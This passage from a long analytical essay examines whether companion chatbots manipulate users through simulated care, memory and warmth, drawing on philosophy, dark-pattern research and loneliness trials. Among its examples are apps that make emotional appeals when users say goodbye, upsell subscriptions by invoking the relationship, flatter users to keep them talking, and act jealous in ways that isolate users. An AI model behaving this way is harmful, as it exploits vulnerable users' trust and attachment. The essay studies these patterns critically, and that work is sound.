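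The results in the table should not be tallied like votes. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests that in practical cases, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether it is objectionable. With chatbots, that feature is usually a show of understanding or care that the chatbot does not have.

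### The argument from false signs

Critics can argue from that feature without settling the definition. When a friend remembers an interview, asks a good question about it or says that she missed someone, she shows that she understands and cares. People respond by trusting her and telling her more. A chatbot displays the same signs without the understanding or the care, and the company that runs it profits from a response that people would normally give only to someone who cared about them.

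The claim about signs has good support. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had at some time found a chatbot empathic. Participants took it as evidence of understanding when a person or chatbot remembered details, asked insightful follow-up questions or went beyond repeating the participant's words. Between people, remembering is a fairly reliable sign because it takes effort. A friend can remember only so many other people's appointments, so the ones she remembers probably matter to her. Software can easily store an appointment for every user, so its memory is not evidence that any of them matter to it. Companies sometimes claim outright that their chatbots care. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) quote Replika's homepage, which introduced it as "The AI companion who cares."

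There is less evidence that the signs cause disclosure. Participants told Cao and colleagues that a chatbot's detailed understanding and helpfulness led them to share more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. But these were self-reports, and the researchers had recruited only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot. Cao and colleagues also cite work by Lee and colleagues, whose participants disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. That is better evidence that simulated feeling has an effect separate from helpfulness, since a chatbot can be helpful without claiming to feel anything.

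Disclosing something to a chatbot doesn't prove that the user trusts it, either. One man in the interviews raised privacy before he was asked about it, wondering "who knows where what you type into a prompt goes". He still used chatbots every day and gave companionship or therapy as one of his purposes.

Almost all the participants in the interviews regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation, and most thought it could not share their feelings or care about them, but they confided in it anyway. If feigned care manipulates people only by making them believe in it, it did not manipulate most of these participants. Critics can answer that a sign may influence people who don't believe it, as Zaire's advertisements did. Noggle's account allows for this, because it covers emotions as well as beliefs, and someone can feel cared for while knowing that nobody cares. One participant said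 that with AI "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in its empathy, because that is more comforting. But he seems to have been describing something he did for himself, and it would be strange to say that the company had manipulated him into it.

Joshi and colleagues argue that emotional language and simulated vulnerability, when switched on by default, encourage attachment that companies can exploit for data, engagement or money. They drew their list of dark patterns from earlier research and describe how each could affect users, but they didn't measure how often those effects occur. Attachment doesn't guarantee a profit, since Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 despite its large and engaged user base. But the argument doesn't depend on a company's success, because a company can exploit its users and still fail.

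It is less clear whether feigned understanding would be manipulation if nobody gained from it. Prospect's article on chatbots, which goes back to ELIZA, claims in its subheading that emotional manipulation "has been hardwired into AI right from the beginning". But Weizenbaum was not selling anything, and there is no sign that he wanted anything from the secretary who asked him to leave the room. It seems more natural to say that she responded to false signs of understanding than that he manipulated her. If so, false signs of understanding do not amount to manipulation by themselves, and the critics' case also depends on the company's interest in the user's response.

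That interest affects how a company chooses a chatbot's words. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. A company that tries twenty greetings and keeps whichever brings the most people back is treating words as levers, even if all its employees are kind. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation when nobody intended it. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that technology can manipulate people without having intentions.

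### Objections and replies

Novels and plays also move people by pretence. An actor who weeps on stage isn't sad about the events of the play, and people don't accuse him of wrongful manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists playing on the emotions in drama as a case where manipulation may not be wrong at all.

Critics can reply that an actor's tears are about the character's life, while "I missed you" is about the user's own conduct and gives her a reason to change it. A theatre audience also knows where the play stops. Replika's claim to be a companion "who cares" appeared on its homepage, and customers don't normally read a company's description of its product as fiction. This reply holds for a companion that a company presents as caring about its customers, but it is much weaker when a user has written a character's backstory herself and asked it to pine for her. If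 that character says it missed her, the objection from fiction seems right.

Another objection is that some chatbots may really understand their users, at least in a functional sense. If understanding someone means forming an accurate picture of their situation and responding to it well, then a chatbot that works out which flash trigger fits a diver's camera housing understands something about the diver's problem. The people Cao and colleagues interviewed were willing to say that chatbots understood them, and one called it understanding "on a theoretical level". This objection is a serious problem for the claim that all apparent understanding is fake, but defenders of the view can drop that claim and base their argument on care instead.

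Someone could also define care functionally, and say that a chatbot cares about a user if it reliably acts for her good, whatever it does or doesn't feel. People could then check the claim "the AI companion who cares" by looking at whether the chatbot tells a user she is wrong when she needs to hear it, and whether it encourages her to ring her sister even though the conversation will end. The claim would have some justification if the chatbot did these things, but would be false even by this generous definition if it flattered her and kept her talking.

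True statements can mislead people, which answers the simpler objection that the interview reminder deceives no one because it is true. A man who says "I haven't had a drink all day" at nine in the morning may be telling the truth while hoping that his listener will draw the wrong conclusion. Similarly, "I remember your interview is tomorrow" suggests that somebody has been thinking about the user. "Your saved notes list an interview tomorrow" gives the same useful information without that suggestion. A user's reaction to the second version would show whether she valued the information or the idea that someone had remembered her.

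Even then the deception is slight, because she knows she is using software and can correct the impression with a moment's thought. Accusing a company of manipulation over the word "remember" alone would be excessive. The complaint is stronger when a product uses such impressions to get something from her, such as another hour of conversation or a secret she would otherwise have kept.

Lastly, the view may condemn too much. People constantly say things they don't quite feel, such as that they are delighted to meet a stranger or that they love a present, and shops send customers emails that say "We miss you!" Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, calls manipulation "pervasive in our lives" and argues that it is "not even typically bad", since much of it puts people at ease and helps them get along. If a chatbot's "I missed you" is no worse than the shop's email, there is little need for a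 philosophical argument about it.

The usual reply is that nobody takes the shoe shop's email literally. Politeness does little harm because people know roughly how much of it to believe, most of them from years of practice. A companion chatbot, by contrast, says "I missed you" in a private conversation, after weeks of confidences, to someone who may not have heard it from anyone else that month. Some users will dismiss this as easily as the email, but P10's worry about Day's feelings suggests that others won't.

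This reply gives critics a reason to treat chatbots differently from shops, but it also makes their case depend on how individual users interpret specific sentences. Cohen and Klenk both deny that manipulation is wrong by definition, so showing that a sentence is manipulative does not show that a company should not use it. A common position is that manipulation is wrong unless something about the situation excuses it, as when an actor performs in a theatre. On that view, companies that sell simulated affection would need an excuse, and the most obvious is that their users know the affection is simulated and want it anyway.

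## The view that it is welcome comfort and play

Many users of companion chatbots know that the affection is simulated. Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend called Leo, says she doesn't believe he is real, "but the effects that he has on my life are real." Another woman compared her chatbot romance to romance novels, which people read "even though you know it's not true". Voinea, Register and colleagues, who collect these remarks, think they show people playing along with a fiction rather than being deluded by it.

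Some company heads, psychologists and therapists also defend the comfort that chatbots offer. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, who grants that physical company is better when people can get it but says they "just don't have as much connection as they want". The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in a paper with three colleagues that AI might "make for better company than many real people do", a line he repeats in *AI is about to solve loneliness. That's a problem* (2025). TechRadar's *'Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful'* takes its headline from a therapist. On this view, nobody has tricked an adult who picks a companion chatbot, knows what it is and enjoys it.

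### Pretence that both sides understand

The philosopher Kendall Walton compared fiction to children's games of make-believe. When a child playing doctor uses a cup as a stethoscope, the cup is a "prop" that guides what the players imagine. A novel is also a prop, and Voinea and colleagues say the text a chatbot generates is one too. Someone watching a horror film about snakes feels afraid without believing there is a snake in the room, so having a strong feeling doesn't prove that a person holds a false belief.

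Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's outputs are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". If so, "I missed you" is a line in a game rather than a lie, because nobody has asserted anything. The user supplies many of the other lines. Ayrin, for example, chose Leo's personality, though the model later added that Leo had two other lovers.

The philosopher Tom Roberts supports this view by pointing to how people treat chatbots between conversations. In Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he argues that people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, and don't worry that it is bored while they are out. But P10 did worry about Day's feelings. And in a survey that De Freitas (2026) describes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Replika users expected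 to mourn their companion more than any other technology listed, though less than a pet. This doesn't refute Roberts, since people can also mourn a fictional character, but it does show how much make-believe can matter to the people engaged in it.

The defence that this is play works only if the company presents it as play. Character.AI put a notice where users type, warning that "everything Characters say is made up." Replika, however, presented the care as real on its homepage and in its app store listing, which promised that the app "genuinely cares about you".

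### What fifteen minutes of being heard can do

Even if nobody is deceived, the comfort may not be worth having. The best evidence that it is comes from experiments by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one, they randomly assigned online workers to 15 minutes with a chatbot, a chatbot posing as a person, another participant, YouTube or nothing. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

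| 15 minutes with | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot presented as an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| A chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

People who knew they were talking to an AI still felt less lonely afterwards, so the relief did not depend on deceiving them. Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary between people), which psychologists usually call a small effect. The drop was almost the same size after talking to a person, but that person was an anonymous stranger. Groups of around 50 are also too small to show that two effects are equal. The researchers recruited 601 people but analysed only 227, mainly because half the recruits failed a confusing question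 about the survey itself. The results held up when the researchers included those people.

In a later experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues tested what made the chatbot helpful by giving the same model, GPT-4, three different sets of instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a warm companion and by 2.1 after a chat with a formal, unemotional assistant. It didn't fall at all with a bot that would only do grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants also rated how heard they felt, with averages of 71 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited bot. Feeling heard accounted for more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did, though people who already felt better may have rated the chatbot more favorably.

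The longest of these experiments lasted a week. The 314 people who completed a 15-minute chat every day averaged 36.6 before each session and 30.7 after it. On four of the seven days, their scores after chatting were significantly lower than those of a comparison group that only answered the questions. De Freitas now describes the relief as acute rather than durable, because it did not build up from one session to the next. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), likewise calls the reductions "momentary" and says that distraction and talking about oneself do not explain them on their own.

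A trial at the University of British Columbia was less encouraging. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those students and 2% in each of the other two groups. Students who chatted with Sam did end up in a less negative mood than those who kept a journal. The findings may conflict largely because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness just after a chat, while the Canadian researchers measured it on day 15. De Freitas also objects that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that Sam may have had no memory between sessions.

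Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) got a worse result in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*. They asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The people who talked to the AI became lonelier and ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the study had 12,365 participants, and those who talked to the AI found the conversations pleasant.

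Defenders can say that these participants talked to an AI because researchers asked them to, while the argument from consent is about people who seek it out. This is fair, but it applies equally to the experiments that found a benefit. Leaving aside effects over months, the evidence supports the claim that chatting with a warm bot makes many people less lonely for a while. Most comforts, such as a cup of tea, do no more than that, and people don't expect them to.

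### What memory adds

Defenders also say that memory makes a chatbot's help useful. This is hard to dispute for practical help. It is also plausible for personal talk, since someone who has explained her mother's illness once may not want to explain it again every evening.

But the loneliness experiments give this argument little support. The chatbot in the table had no information from earlier conversations. The one in the week-long experiment kept a summary of each user, up to 200 words long, but it relieved loneliness most on the first day, when it started with no summary. Novelty may have helped that day, but the relief didn't grow as the chatbot gathered more information. People apparently felt heard because of how the chatbot responded to what they had just typed. Memory may still save users effort, but these results don't show that lonely users need a company to keep a file on them.

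### Comfort and paternalism

Taking simulated affection away from lonely adults because it is inauthentic would be paternalistic, and anyone who proposes it has to explain why those adults should go without it for the sake of a value they may not share. De Freitas and colleagues quote a reviewer of the chatbot Cleverbot who seems to have understood the product perfectly well: "It's only fun for lonely people but it's fun".

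Bloom's defence depends on what the alternative is. Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) points out that some people have neither the money for psychotherapy nor loving friends and family to talk to. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked with a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger thinks a chatbot can't replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing".

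The charge of paternalism is weaker against rules that aim to prevent harm. TechRadar reports that Chinese regulations in force since July 2026 forbid AI tools to "induce emotional dependence or addiction". A person can support that without caring whether affection is authentic. Bloom himself tells Falk, in *Paul Bloom*, that people benefit from friction with others who disagree with them, and that constant flattery from AI could do real psychological damage. Adults are free to give up that friction, but someone whose AI companion always agrees with them may not notice they have given it up.

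### Cards, stars and the horoscope column

People have used fortune-telling as a game for centuries, and much of the same defence applies to it. Friends who draw tarot cards on New Year's Eve are marking an occasion, and they can enjoy it without believing the cards' predictions. A reading can also help someone think. A woman who can't decide about a job might toss a coin, feel disappointed when it comes up heads, and so discover what she wanted. The toss helps her even though it carries no information about her, and a tarot card can help in the same way.

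Most people regard newspaper horoscopes as harmless, and defenders ask why a chatbot's should be any different. One difference is that a newspaper prints the same paragraph for roughly a twelfth of its readers, who can't ask it follow-up questions. The other eleven signs are on the same page, so a sceptical reader can check another sign and find that it fits just as well. A chatbot gives its reading in private, may draw on saved notes about the user, and will answer "Will he come back?" as many times as the user asks.

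Despite those differences, a chatbot reading could help the user reflect more than a column could, for example by explaining that the card is random and asking what she would do if he did come back. But a company can defend a reading as entertainment only if it sells it as entertainment. Cece sells its "AI Virtual Counselor" as mental health support, so it can't use that defence, however its users see the readings.

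### Where consent is weakest

Users agree to a companion chatbot before they know how they will come to feel about it. In one survey that De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, though they may have signed up for an amusing app. Defenders can answer that affection always works this way, and that nobody buys a puppy knowing how much its death will hurt. They say what matters is that users can leave whenever they like.

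This defence therefore depends on users being able to leave easily. De Freitas, whose experiments are the best evidence of benefit, also co-wrote a study which found that many companion apps respond with emotional manipulation when users say goodbye, according to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025). A company whose app does this can't defend it by saying that users are free to leave. Voinea and colleagues add that chatbots are "leaky" fiction. Unlike a novel, a chatbot has no ending and is always available, in a window that looks like the one people use to text their friends. They recommend reminders that the character is fictional, which defenders of play could accept without giving up anything important.

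The argument from adult choice doesn't apply to children. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion, 13% used one daily, and a third had discussed something important or serious with one instead of a person. The case for play is stronger, since 18% of them used companions to practise social interactions. Defenders can accept strict limits for children and still object to the same limits for adults, as most people do with alcohol.

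The evidence on people in crisis is mixed. In a study of Replika users that De Freitas cites, 3% said the app had helped to stop them from killing themselves. But he also cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm. Defenders say the fair comparison is with whatever help the person would otherwise have had, which at three in the morning may be none. That argument is persuasive for someone who is lonely, but if the person is suicidal, a bad reply could be worse than no reply, and someone in that state is in no position to evaluate a product. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the British Columbia trial, suggests that companions might still be valuable to isolated people such as elderly adults. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests that companions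 may harm some of the people who most need comfort.

Someone who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet hasn't chosen a companion. She usually hasn't chosen what it remembers either, since ChatGPT saves most notes without being asked. Defenders reply that a memory that asked permission for every note would be useless, because people can't predict what they will later want it to recall, and that users can switch it off. That is a good argument for saving practical details, such as the make of a camera housing, but it doesn't justify messages like "I missed you", which aren't needed to help with a spreadsheet. De Freitas and colleagues made the same model warm or formal by changing its instructions, so a company could easily make the plain version the default and let users ask for the affectionate one.

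## The view that it depends on how attachment is used

A customer may like a barber who remembers that her daughter has exams coming up, but she would like him less if he used the exams to sell her a tutoring course. On the middle view, the same goes for chatbots. Memory, warmth and even birth-chart readings are acceptable in themselves, and so is the trust they produce, but a company does wrong when it uses that trust against the user's interests to get more of her time, data or money.

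Joshi and colleagues give the fullest statement of this view in their May 2026 report for the Center for Democracy & Technology. They grant that some users want an affectionate chatbot, but conclude that welcome features can become manipulative if the company later uses people's attachment to sell them things, or if long conversations draw them away from other activities and people. However, they think companies should entirely avoid a few practices, such as playing on users' emotions and slipping extra items into a purchase.

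### Thirty-seven patterns in five groups

Joshi and colleagues started from earlier research on websites, games and other technologies, which had produced hundreds of lists of dark patterns. They kept the patterns that could apply to a chatbot, worked out what each might look like there, and looked for examples in published reports and in their own trial conversations. They then sorted the remaining 37 into five groups.

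| Group | Patterns | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting data and memory | 9 | Meta's chatbot replied "Cross my heart" when researchers asked it to keep a secret, though company staff may read chats |
| Misleading information | 8 | Replika lets users choose "mental wellbeing or stress management" as their purpose |
| Prolonging engagement | 4 | Replika rewards users for logging in every day for a week |
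| False social and emotional connection | 7 | A companion talks about a film it "watched" |
| Pressure to pay | 9 | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that he or she could not open without paying |

Basing the list on old patterns makes it easy to check against earlier research, but it can also make ordinary help look sinister. In one trial, a researcher asked ChatGPT how to make sense of lab results. ChatGPT offered to interpret the report if the user shared the details, and suggested leaving out names and ID numbers. Joshi and colleagues classify this as "Safety Blackmail", a term for the practice of demanding extra personal details from someone who has just reset a password on a website. The term seems wrong for an offer that most people with a confusing lab report would welcome.

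### The patterns that work through attachment

"Playacting" can mean telling a false, touching story to sell a product. A companion chatbot that sounds excited when its user buys the premium version does much the same. But Joshi and colleagues also apply the term to invented backstories, claimed memories and talk of feelings, which they accept would include many chatbot conversations. Because some users want this, Joshi and colleagues mainly object to companies making it the default. The company Kindroid has even created social media accounts for its companions, where paying users can post on a companion's behalf.

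A related pattern is faking capabilities, such as empathy. How much this matters depends on what the user relies on the chatbot for. A user who enjoys a companion's opinion of a film loses little if it has never watched one, but a user who chooses "mental wellbeing" from Replika's menu may be counting on help that the product can't give.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "emotional manipulation through hyper-personalization" for tailoring persuasion to a user's inferred personality or to what has worked on her before. Their example is a chatbot that mentions a user's past loneliness to keep her talking. This is the pattern that makes chatbot memory most worrying, because a company could use its notes on a user as a record of how to persuade her. They name no product that manipulates users this way.

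In another pattern, a company targets users when they are vulnerable, for instance by showing someone an advertisement when her self-esteem is low. Joshi and colleagues write that "currently we do not have evidence of companies using this tactic", but they warn that a model optimised for engagement could end up using people's most intimate disclosures to keep them talking.

The term "teasers" covers two things. In games, a teaser is a free portion of something that the player must pay to finish. Replika's blurred selfies worked similarly, though Joshi and colleagues list them as bait and switch. When the user couldn't open one, the chatbot replied, "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together". The word "together" makes a subscription sound like a step in the relationship. The other kind of teaser is a hook at the end of a reply, such as ChatGPT's "If you want, I'll tell you what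 it is". It takes the user's time instead of their money, and it works through curiosity, so it doesn't need attachment.

None of this shows how common the patterns are. Joshi and colleagues call their examples indicative, and some of the patterns are only possibilities. For example, no one has yet seen a company threaten to delete a companion's memories unless the user pays. Michal Luria, one of the three authors, told 404 Media for *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* that dark patterns are common and affect all the major chatbots. An example or two of each pattern can't establish that, though it may well be right. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) does measure one of the patterns, emotional appeals to users who say goodbye.

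### A test with two questions

Applying the middle view to a product requires distinguishing the use of attachment from its misuse. The two most useful questions are whether the company would keep a feature if it didn't raise usage or revenue, and whether users would endorse the feature's effect on them if they knew about it.

Asking whether a company would keep a feature that brought in no revenue requires some care, because companies drop most things that earn nothing. A café would stop baking cakes if nobody bought them, but that doesn't make the cakes exploitative. The question works better for comparing two versions of a feature that cost the same. "I missed you" costs no more to generate than "Welcome back", so a company that insists on the affectionate version should be able to give a reason other than the extra visits it brings.

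The question is whether users endorse a feature's effect, which they may judge differently from the feature itself. Many would agree that they want a chatbot to remember them, but fewer might agree after learning that they have stayed an hour longer each night since it began mentioning their divorce. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), by Knox, Bradford and colleagues, distinguishes between what people want and what they want to want. A smoker who is trying to quit may want a cigarette now and also want to stop wanting them, and giving her one satisfies only the first desire. If users' considered wishes are what count, the middle of a conversation at midnight is a bad time to ask for their endorsement.

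Suppose a user tells her chatbot in May that her boyfriend has left and that Sunday evenings are the worst part, and the software saves a note. One Sunday in July she writes that she can't settle to anything, and the chatbot replies, "Sundays were hard after the breakup, too. You said ringing your sister helped. Is she around tonight?" Another company's chatbot, given the same note and message, replies, "I know how empty Sundays feel since he left. With Premium I could stay up with you all night, and it's half price until midnight."

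Both replies use the same true fact, and both sound kind. The supportive reply gives better advice than the chatbot could give without the note, so a company would have a reason to keep it even if it earned nothing. That reply may even end the conversation. The paid offer mentions the breakup only to help the sale. The user would probably be happy to learn why the chatbot mentioned her sister, but not that the company mentions breakups because lonely people buy more on Sunday nights. Charging money is acceptable, as it is for therapists, and a plain notice that longer conversations need a subscription would pass the test. Joshi and colleagues recommend keeping the user's bond with the chatbot out of sales messages.

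Other replies are harder to judge. "Tell me about the best Sunday you two had" might help her grieve or keep her up until two in the morning. As with a chatbot's reminder about an interview, the wording alone isn't enough to judge the reply. Internal records might show whether the company chose that style of reply to support users' wellbeing or to lengthen their sessions.

The law lets fiduciaries, such as lawyers and physicians, earn a client's trust but not exploit it. They must act in the client's interest and may not profit at the client's expense without consent. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that companies should owe similar duties when their chatbots present themselves as advisers or companions and people rely on them. One of these, the duty of loyalty, would forbid companies to exploit emotional reliance. Marks is mainly concerned with whether companies "cultivate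 and then betray trust", so a company that only cultivates trust hasn't yet broken the duty. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would likewise let companies pursue engagement as long as the user's interests come first.

### Whether exploitation can be separated from the bond

Some critics doubt that a company can encourage a bond and remain innocent just because it doesn't exploit it. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, compares the company to a financial firm whose adviser spends months learning a client's fears, ambitions and family circumstances, and the client comes to rely on her. The firm can't then say that it never promised anything, because it designed the service to produce that reliance. A companion company can also rewrite the companion's personality overnight, which no firm can do to its advisers. The user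 has nobody in the conversation to hold to account for the change.

This happened in February 2023, when Replika's owner, Luka, removed sexually explicit roleplay from the app. Users described companions they had known for months or years as "cold" or "a different person". Nobody was using the bond to sell users anything. Lange concludes that it is wrong, other things being equal, to encourage the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping this power, even if the company never makes money from users' disclosures and never releases a harmful update.

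That is a gap in the middle view, since anyone looking only for exploitation would have missed what happened to Replika's users. But "other things being equal" means that other reasons, such as the comfort users get, could outweigh the wrong. A supporter of the middle view could also accept Lange's fairly moderate remedies, which include advance notice of personality changes and limits on making money from intimate disclosures.

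A bond can also hurt a user even if the company does nothing to cause the harm. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about how his companion would cope if he could no longer talk to it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), emotional dependence coincided with harm in the relationship 25 times, and trust in the companion's judgement did so 21 times. These counts don't show what caused the harm. One participant was sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else", and isolation may have been most of the problem.

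De Freitas gives defenders of the middle view a partial answer. He argues that the qualities that comfort people, such as validation and constant availability, also make attachment to a companion unusually strong, so a company can't easily offer the comfort without the attachment. Simulated distress, however, makes the user want to look after the companion, so leaving feels like neglect as well as loss. A company could remove the distress and still offer the comfort.

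The warmth could still help the company sell things later. The kind reply about the sister on Sunday would make an offer on Tuesday more persuasive, even if the offer never mentioned the breakup. Judging messages one at a time would miss this effect, so the revenue question has to cover how the company uses the whole relationship.

### Who decides what is good for the user

The charge of paternalism applies to the middle view too, because someone has to decide what a user's interests are. A widower might talk to a companion chatbot for three hours every night and give up a bridge club he never much liked. Joshi and colleagues would count it against the product if it had steered him away from other people, but he might say that his evenings have improved.

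Erickson admits that a person's "best interest" varies between cultures and that protecting it can conflict with autonomy. He thinks a chatbot with fiduciary duties could still give a user advice on vapes if it warned of the risks, as a good adviser would. He suggests considering how severe and how likely a harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it affects anyone else. These criteria are sensible for vaping, but they don't determine how many hours of companionship are too many.

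Asking the user whether he endorses how a chatbot uses his attachment leaves the decision to him, but the attachment may affect his answer. Someone who can't imagine an evening without his companion may endorse almost anything that lets him keep it. Yet if outsiders overrule him whenever he says yes, they are imposing their own opinion while appearing to ask for his. Asking about particular tactics is probably more useful than asking about the whole relationship. A widower can love his companion and still object when he learns that it sounds hurt at eleven because this keeps him talking until midnight.

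### Judging the harm instead

It might be simpler to drop the word "manipulation" and judge a chatbot as people judge a kettle that gives electric shocks, without asking whether the manufacturer meant to trick anyone. In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero proposes treating companions as products that can be defective, and lawyers have already made this argument in court. Designing a companion to encourage dependence could count as a design defect, and a company that knows its product harms vulnerable users could be liable for failing to warn them. She wants people to keep the benefits of companions, and she expects courts to work out the standards gradually. In an interview for TechRadar's *‘Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool’*, she says the challenge is to identify when companies go beyond legitimate profit-seeking.

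Knox and colleagues define a companion as harmful to someone if it leaves that person worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The definition doesn't mention manipulation. Suppose a companion acts jealous and its user stops seeing her friends. Even if she is better off than she was with no companion, it has harmed her if a more responsibly designed one would have given her the same comfort without isolating her.

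This standard would cover unintended harm, including harm from an update like Replika's. But it only postpones the moral argument, because people still have to agree on what responsible design is. Knox and colleagues also count deception and reduced autonomy among the basic harms, which brings back much of the dispute about manipulation. And the standard can miss a wrong that does little damage. If the woman with the empty Sundays ignores the half-price offer, she is hardly worse off, yet the company still tried to use her breakup to make a sale.

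The comparison with a kettle is also limited, because a kettle gives a shock at a particular moment, while a companion chatbot may isolate someone over a year without producing one clearly defective sentence. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes law professor Clare Huntington's proposal to borrow from family law, which protects people in intimate relationships where one side has more power.

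Emotional injuries are hard to take to court. Knox and colleagues explain that in the United States, a claim for purely emotional harm succeeds only if the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe harm and acted in a way that a civilised community would find intolerable. Mobley's *The Six Harms Doctrine* defines such injuries using established clinical measures to make them easier to prove.

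A high score on a clinical measure would still not show what caused it. Video-game companies have defeated lawsuits by arguing that the players were already prone to obsessive behaviour. A companion-app company could make a similar argument about its heaviest users, many of whom may have been lonely before they installed the app. To win, users who sued would need evidence that the chatbot had made them dependent.

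## Does feeling known make users dependent?

People who blame chatbot memory for emotional dependence need the same kind of evidence. The most direct test of how feeling known affects people comes from Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in the answer because Google's chatbot, Gemini, personalises its replies. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 adults talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days.

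### Feeling known without feeling closer

The researchers set a topic for each day, such as an old hurt or a difficult conversation the participant needed to have. Participants had already completed a long questionnaire about their personality, values and recent life. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the survey group, the model received a summary of the person's questionnaire answers. In the memory group, it received summaries of their earlier conversations. In the control group, it started afresh each day.

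Participants noticed the personalisation. When they rated how well the chatbot knew them and tailored its replies, the memory group scored 0.67 standard deviations above the control group and the survey group scored 0.79 above it, both sizeable differences. But neither group felt closer to the chatbot than the control group did. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points with each session in all three groups, and the group averages over the five days were within 0.06 points of one another.

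The trial could still have missed a modest effect. The published figures suggest that the survey group's closeness scores could plausibly differ from the control group's by anywhere from 0.2 points lower to 0.3 points higher. Two extra days of conversation added about 0.3 points, so feeling known might increase closeness by as much as two more days of use would, but probably not much more. Closeness is also different from dependence, and Akbulut and colleagues did not test whether anyone found it hard to stop.

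In the chat logs, personal disclosures increased faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the two groups rated their conversations as similarly intimate. People may therefore disclose more to a chatbot that has memory without noticing that they do. But this analysis was exploratory, and the difference in the average number of disclosures (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance.

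The results on advice are also exploratory. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 of a standard deviation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, although the memory chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. They acknowledge in a footnote that the instructions on how to personalise, which were the same for both personalised chatbots, may explain the difference. Advice-taking rose in every group in later sessions.

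The researchers had registered comfort with human advisers as an outcome in advance. By the end, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had been at the start. The survey group showed no such drop, and its members were 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts than the control group. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that talking to one caused the drop. But it gives no sign that memory made people less comfortable with human advice, because the memory group did no worse than the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing.

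Five days is a short time to become dependent on a chatbot, and by the last session the memory chatbot had only four conversations to draw on. It was also instructed to personalise subtly and never to say that it had a summary. If it knew that someone liked quiet places, for example, it was to suggest the library without saying why. The trial therefore tested subtle personalisation, not a companion that says "I remember your interview is tomorrow."

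The chatbot was also probably calmer than many products. In a pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers instructed it not to. They say they did this in all three groups, but of the published prompts, only the one for the personalised chatbots includes the instruction. If the control chatbot never received it, that chatbot may have escalated emotional content in ways that made people feel closer to it, which would have hidden an effect of personalisation.

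### Warmth has more effect than memory

Companion chatbots usually combine memory with simulated care, so it is hard to tell which one produces attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied them separately in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled its warmth by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity, at one of five strengths. The chatbot was formal and impersonal at the coldest setting, while at the warmest it joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and took an interest in the user.

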